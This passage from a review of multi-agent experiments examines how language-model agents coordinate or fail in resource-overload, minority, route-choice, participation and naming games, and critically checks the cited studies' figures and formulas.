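Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads largely to agents that reason alike and so make similar choices. If any two agents' requests have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand among *N* agents is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be if they chose independently. A correlation of 0.1 raises the variance by 30% with four agents and makes it almost 11 times as large with 100.

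But correlation alone cannot explain the result for the larger models. An overload needs at least three requests, so if demand averaged two units, overloads could occur in at most two-thirds of rounds. The larger models overloaded more often than that, so they must have asked for more than two units on average.

Under these payoffs, the agents had some reason to overload the resource. When three agents ask, none of them gains by holding back, because only two requests would then remain and those who held back would lose, so three requests in every round is a Nash equilibrium. If all four agents ask with the same probability, the equilibrium is for each to ask about 65% of the time, which causes an overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this figure, so they may have done about as well as self-interested agents could be expected to. The larger models did worse.

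The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak because the 43 runs differed in several other respects, including how Mori and Johnson added randomness and which personalities they gave the agents. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three larger models sharing one unit, demand exceeded supply in 25% of rounds when all the agents were "cautious" and in 89% when all were "optimistic".

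The 72.5% overload rate is hard to reconcile with another result. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into three types by their behaviour. In groups of four, 19 of the 20 larger-model agents belonged to a type whose members took part in an overload in 21% of rounds on average. But each overload involved at least three of the four agents, so if overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent took part in one in at least 54% of rounds. The two figures could not both describe the same runs, even if the type's other members had never taken part in an overload.

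### When the supply is large or small

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the supply from one to six units for seven agents. The models had only 124 to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. They did not reason about the game at all:

1. Each model received a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next number.
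2. A separate program used the prediction to calculate the probability that demand would stay within the supply. The agents themselves never saw the supply.
3. Each agent had a disposition between 0 and 1. At 1 it followed this probability when deciding whether to ask, at 0 it did the opposite, and in between it mixed the two.
4. In the versions with learning, an agent's disposition changed in response to its results.

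When there were fewer than about half as many units as agents, learning and a mixture of models increased overloads compared with coin flips. Above that point, they brought overloads close to zero. Johnson also tested a version in which agents could sense one another and form groups. With two units, grouping reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points compared with learning alone, but when units were plentiful, it made overloads slightly more common.

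Part of this pattern comes from how Johnson set up the comparison. The probability in the coin-flip version was the number of units divided by the number of agents, so the coin-flippers' average demand always equalled the supply without any learning. With one unit for seven agents, they would cause an overload 26% of the time, compared with 92% for the agents that learned and formed groups.

When units were plentiful, the same rule made the coin-flippers look worse. With five units, they ask for five on average and cause an overload 36% of the time. The agents in groups typically made only three or four requests, so they rarely exceeded the supply but often left a unit or two unused. Demand stayed near half the population because groups with opposite dispositions tended to take turns, which explains why the results changed when supply was about half the population.

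Johnson recommends identical cheap software when charging points for electric cars are scarce, and diverse models that learn when they are plentiful. But in the experiment, the identical software was a coin flip whose odds someone had set based on the supply, so identical models without that information might not do as well. The models tested are also far smaller than those behind most current agents, though Johnson argues that small devices without an internet connection might use them.

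### When too many agents have the best model

In the minority game, the less crowded side wins. If only some agents use a stronger model, it can help them predict the crowd and avoid it. But if too many agents do this, they end up on the same side and crowd it themselves. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) worked out when this happens.

Suppose past results lead agents with the weaker model to favour one side slightly, so that each picks it with probability 1/2 + ε. An agent with the stronger model detects this and picks the other side with probability *q* > 1/2. Each choice of the favoured side counts as +1 and each choice of the other side as −1.

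- A weaker agent's average is (1/2 + ε) − (1/2 − ε) = 2ε.
- A stronger agent's average is (1 − *q*) − *q* = −(2*q* − 1).
- If a share *f* of the agents have the stronger model, the average over everyone is 2ε(1 − *f*) − (2*q* − 1)*f*.

While this average is positive, the favoured side is the more crowded one, and the stronger agents tend to win. It reaches zero at the threshold share

*f*\* = 2ε/(2ε + 2*q* − 1).

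If ε is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8, the threshold is 25%. A more reliable model has a lower threshold, because each stronger agent adds more to the crowd on the other side. With *q* = 1, the threshold is about 17%.

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the stronger agents herd or share. If they *herd*, they all keep following the same rule, so they fill the side they expected to be empty and lose to the weaker agents. If they *share*, some of them stay on the favoured side so that the other side remains in the minority. In a large population, their average payoff then exceeds the weaker agents' by as much as 2ε/*f*. This advantage shrinks as more agents adopt the stronger model but never turns into a loss.

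Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Winners got 1 and losers −1. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and they analysed the last 50. The table shows the stronger agents' average payoff minus the weaker agents'.

| Agents with the stronger model | Runs | Measured advantage | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share |
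|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The advantage was gone with two stronger agents and was a clear loss with six, as expected from herding. It disappeared at a share of about 13%, close to the formula's 14% for the estimated values of ε and *q*. But with so few runs, the prediction could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%, so the match is weak evidence for the formula.

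The results for larger numbers of stronger agents are more convincing than the advantage of a single one, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. That agent also lost an average of 0.13 per round, though the others lost more. The loss with six stronger agents appeared in both runs, at −0.25 and −0.41, but it does not prove that these agents were anticipating the crowd's choices. Six of the 11 agents form a majority whenever they choose together, so any shared rule would produce a similar loss.

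A population made up entirely of the stronger model lost 0.40 per agent per round, compared with 0.26 for one made up of the weaker model. Eleven agents flipping coins would lose about 0.25. The weaker agents therefore did about as well as if they had chosen at random, and the stronger ones did worse because their choices were more predictable.

In theory, the stronger agents can avoid herding by sometimes tossing a coin, but they must do so more often as their share of the population grows. In the example with ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, if they are half the population, each must toss a coin slightly more than two-thirds of the time. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number that it could use to randomize its choice. The agents often mentioned the number but seldom based their choice on it, and the stronger model did not regain its advantage.

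### What agents see on the road

On roads, the information in an agent's prompt can determine whether a population settles. Goodyear and colleagues gave 18 agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the same two networks that Rapoport and colleagues had used with people. The agents played 40 rounds in each. A language model has no memory between calls, so each prompt has to describe the earlier rounds. The prompts differed in three ways:

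- Some contained the full exchange so far, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, and others a short summary of each round.
- Some gave the agent's payoff in each round, and others its regret for that round.
- Some described how many agents had taken each route, and others only the agent's own choices.

Averages were again misleading in the network with two equally good routes. Nearly nine agents took each route on average under most prompts. But when agents saw the full exchange, most of them kept switching together, so only about 15% were on the less crowded route in a typical round. When they saw summaries, about 40% were. Goodyear and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that those who saw the full exchange often reacted only to the latest round.

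The other network adds a link that all drivers use in equilibrium, although it makes their trips longer. The table shows how many of the 18 agents used this link on average. Among the 18 people, the average was 14.8.

| What the prompt described | Full exchange | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
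| Regrets and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Agents came closer to equilibrium when their prompts gave summaries, regrets or less information about others. But in this network, being closer to equilibrium meant longer trips, so a prompt that helps agents follow their incentives does not necessarily make them better off. An agent shown its regret also has less to work out, since it is told how much better another route would have been.

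Agents can also settle because they are slow to change. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025), 40 agents chose between two routes for 20 days. The first took 20 minutes plus three for each driver on it, and the second took 40 minutes plus one for each driver. On the first day, all 40 agents chose the first route because it was faster when empty, so their trips took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on the first route and 25 on the second. Every trip then took 65 minutes, and the split stayed the same.

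The agents were instructed to be reluctant to change routes, which helped identical agents make different choices after the same bad trip. Liu, Yang and Yin tested the effect of this reluctance in a related task where 40 agents chose when to leave for work. Without it, the agents overreacted to delays and took longer to settle or never settled. Without a reminder that others were adjusting too, they kept leaving earlier and earlier to avoid one another. These agents therefore spread out partly because their designers had included instructions to prevent overreaction, so their success does not show that language models would spread out without such instructions.

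Instructions can also leave room for motives that are not part of the payoffs. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 agents around a simulated bar with a limit of 60%. The agents developed a motive for going to the bar that was not in their instructions, and their choices changed as they formed a group. They did not fully solve the problem, and Mori and Johnson report that attendance fluctuated slightly above the limit. Takata and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up social preferences from the human writing in their training data.

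Such preferences can help when self-interest leads to a poor result. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents sharing a network's capacity tended to cooperate rather than reach the Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and made clear that one agent's gain was not always another's loss. Most models played their best response when a prompt explicitly told them to.

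### Larger groups that need to gather

Copies are good at matching a single partner, but an agent using a cooperative resource often has to predict what a whole population will do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Machines Meet Each Other* with 50 agents based on GPT-5. Each agent could pay a price to join an activity, and had to predict how many would join. Its payoff from joining was a personal value between 0 and 49, plus a bonus of 0.25 or 0.75 for every other participant, minus the price.

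A smaller version with six agents shows how to find the answer. Their personal values are 1 to 6, the bonus is 0.5 and the price is 4.4. Agents 5 and 6 join whatever the others do. Agent 4 then gets 4 + 2 × 0.5 − 4.4 = 0.6 and joins too. With three others in, agent 3 gets 3 + 3 × 0.5 − 4.4 = 0.1 and also joins. Agent 2 would get 2 + 4 × 0.5 − 4.4 = −0.4 and stays out. Four agents join, which is also what happens if everyone expects four to join.

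The 50 agents did not reach the corresponding answers. They predicted too few participants when the price was low and too many when it was high, and their predictions remained far apart. The gaps were wider when the bonus was larger. In the Huberman–Hogg model, noise similarly pulls a population away from the extremes.

A longer history of earlier rounds brought predictions closer together and nearer to the equilibrium when the price had risen or fallen steadily, but not when it had moved up and down. People who set prices could therefore affect how well such agents coordinate by choosing the order in which prices change.

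This experiment was easier than the six-agent game with resources A and B because it had only one equilibrium at each price, apart from ties. Each additional participant adds at most 0.75 to the others' payoffs, which is too little to offset the drop of 1 in how much the next most interested agent values the activity. The agents failed to find this equilibrium even though they did not have to guess which of several the others would choose. The experiment does not show whether such agents would get stuck on a worse resource.

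Other researchers have asked whether agents can agree when several options are equally good. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, 2024), agents tended to adopt the majority opinion, but this tendency weakened as the group grew. Beyond a critical size, agreement became practically impossible. The critical size grew exponentially with the models' language ability, and for the most advanced models it was larger than a typical informal group of people. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that the agents reached agreement without any reward for doing so.

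Populations can also agree through many separate meetings. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for an object, and a common name can emerge though none of them sees the whole population. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends an experiment of this kind with language models against the objection that the models were only repeating research in their training data. Several models were asked about the game, and all of them assumed they were playing against a single opponent. The strategy that suits that situation would have kept the population from agreeing. The reply concludes that the models respond to their current partner and overlook the population, so any common name arises without their planning it. According to *Opinion dynamics*, a minority of agents can also influence which name wins.

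When people and AI agents have to gather on the same choice, how well they do depends on the share of agents in the group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups tried to agree on how to describe things. When one member in eight was an AI agent, agreement was 8% stronger than in groups of people alone. The agents appeared to move towards the people's way of speaking more than the people moved towards theirs, but the difference was not statistically significant. At intermediate shares, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement was weaker. When most members were agents, agreement was about as strong as with only a few, but the people had adopted the agents' language.
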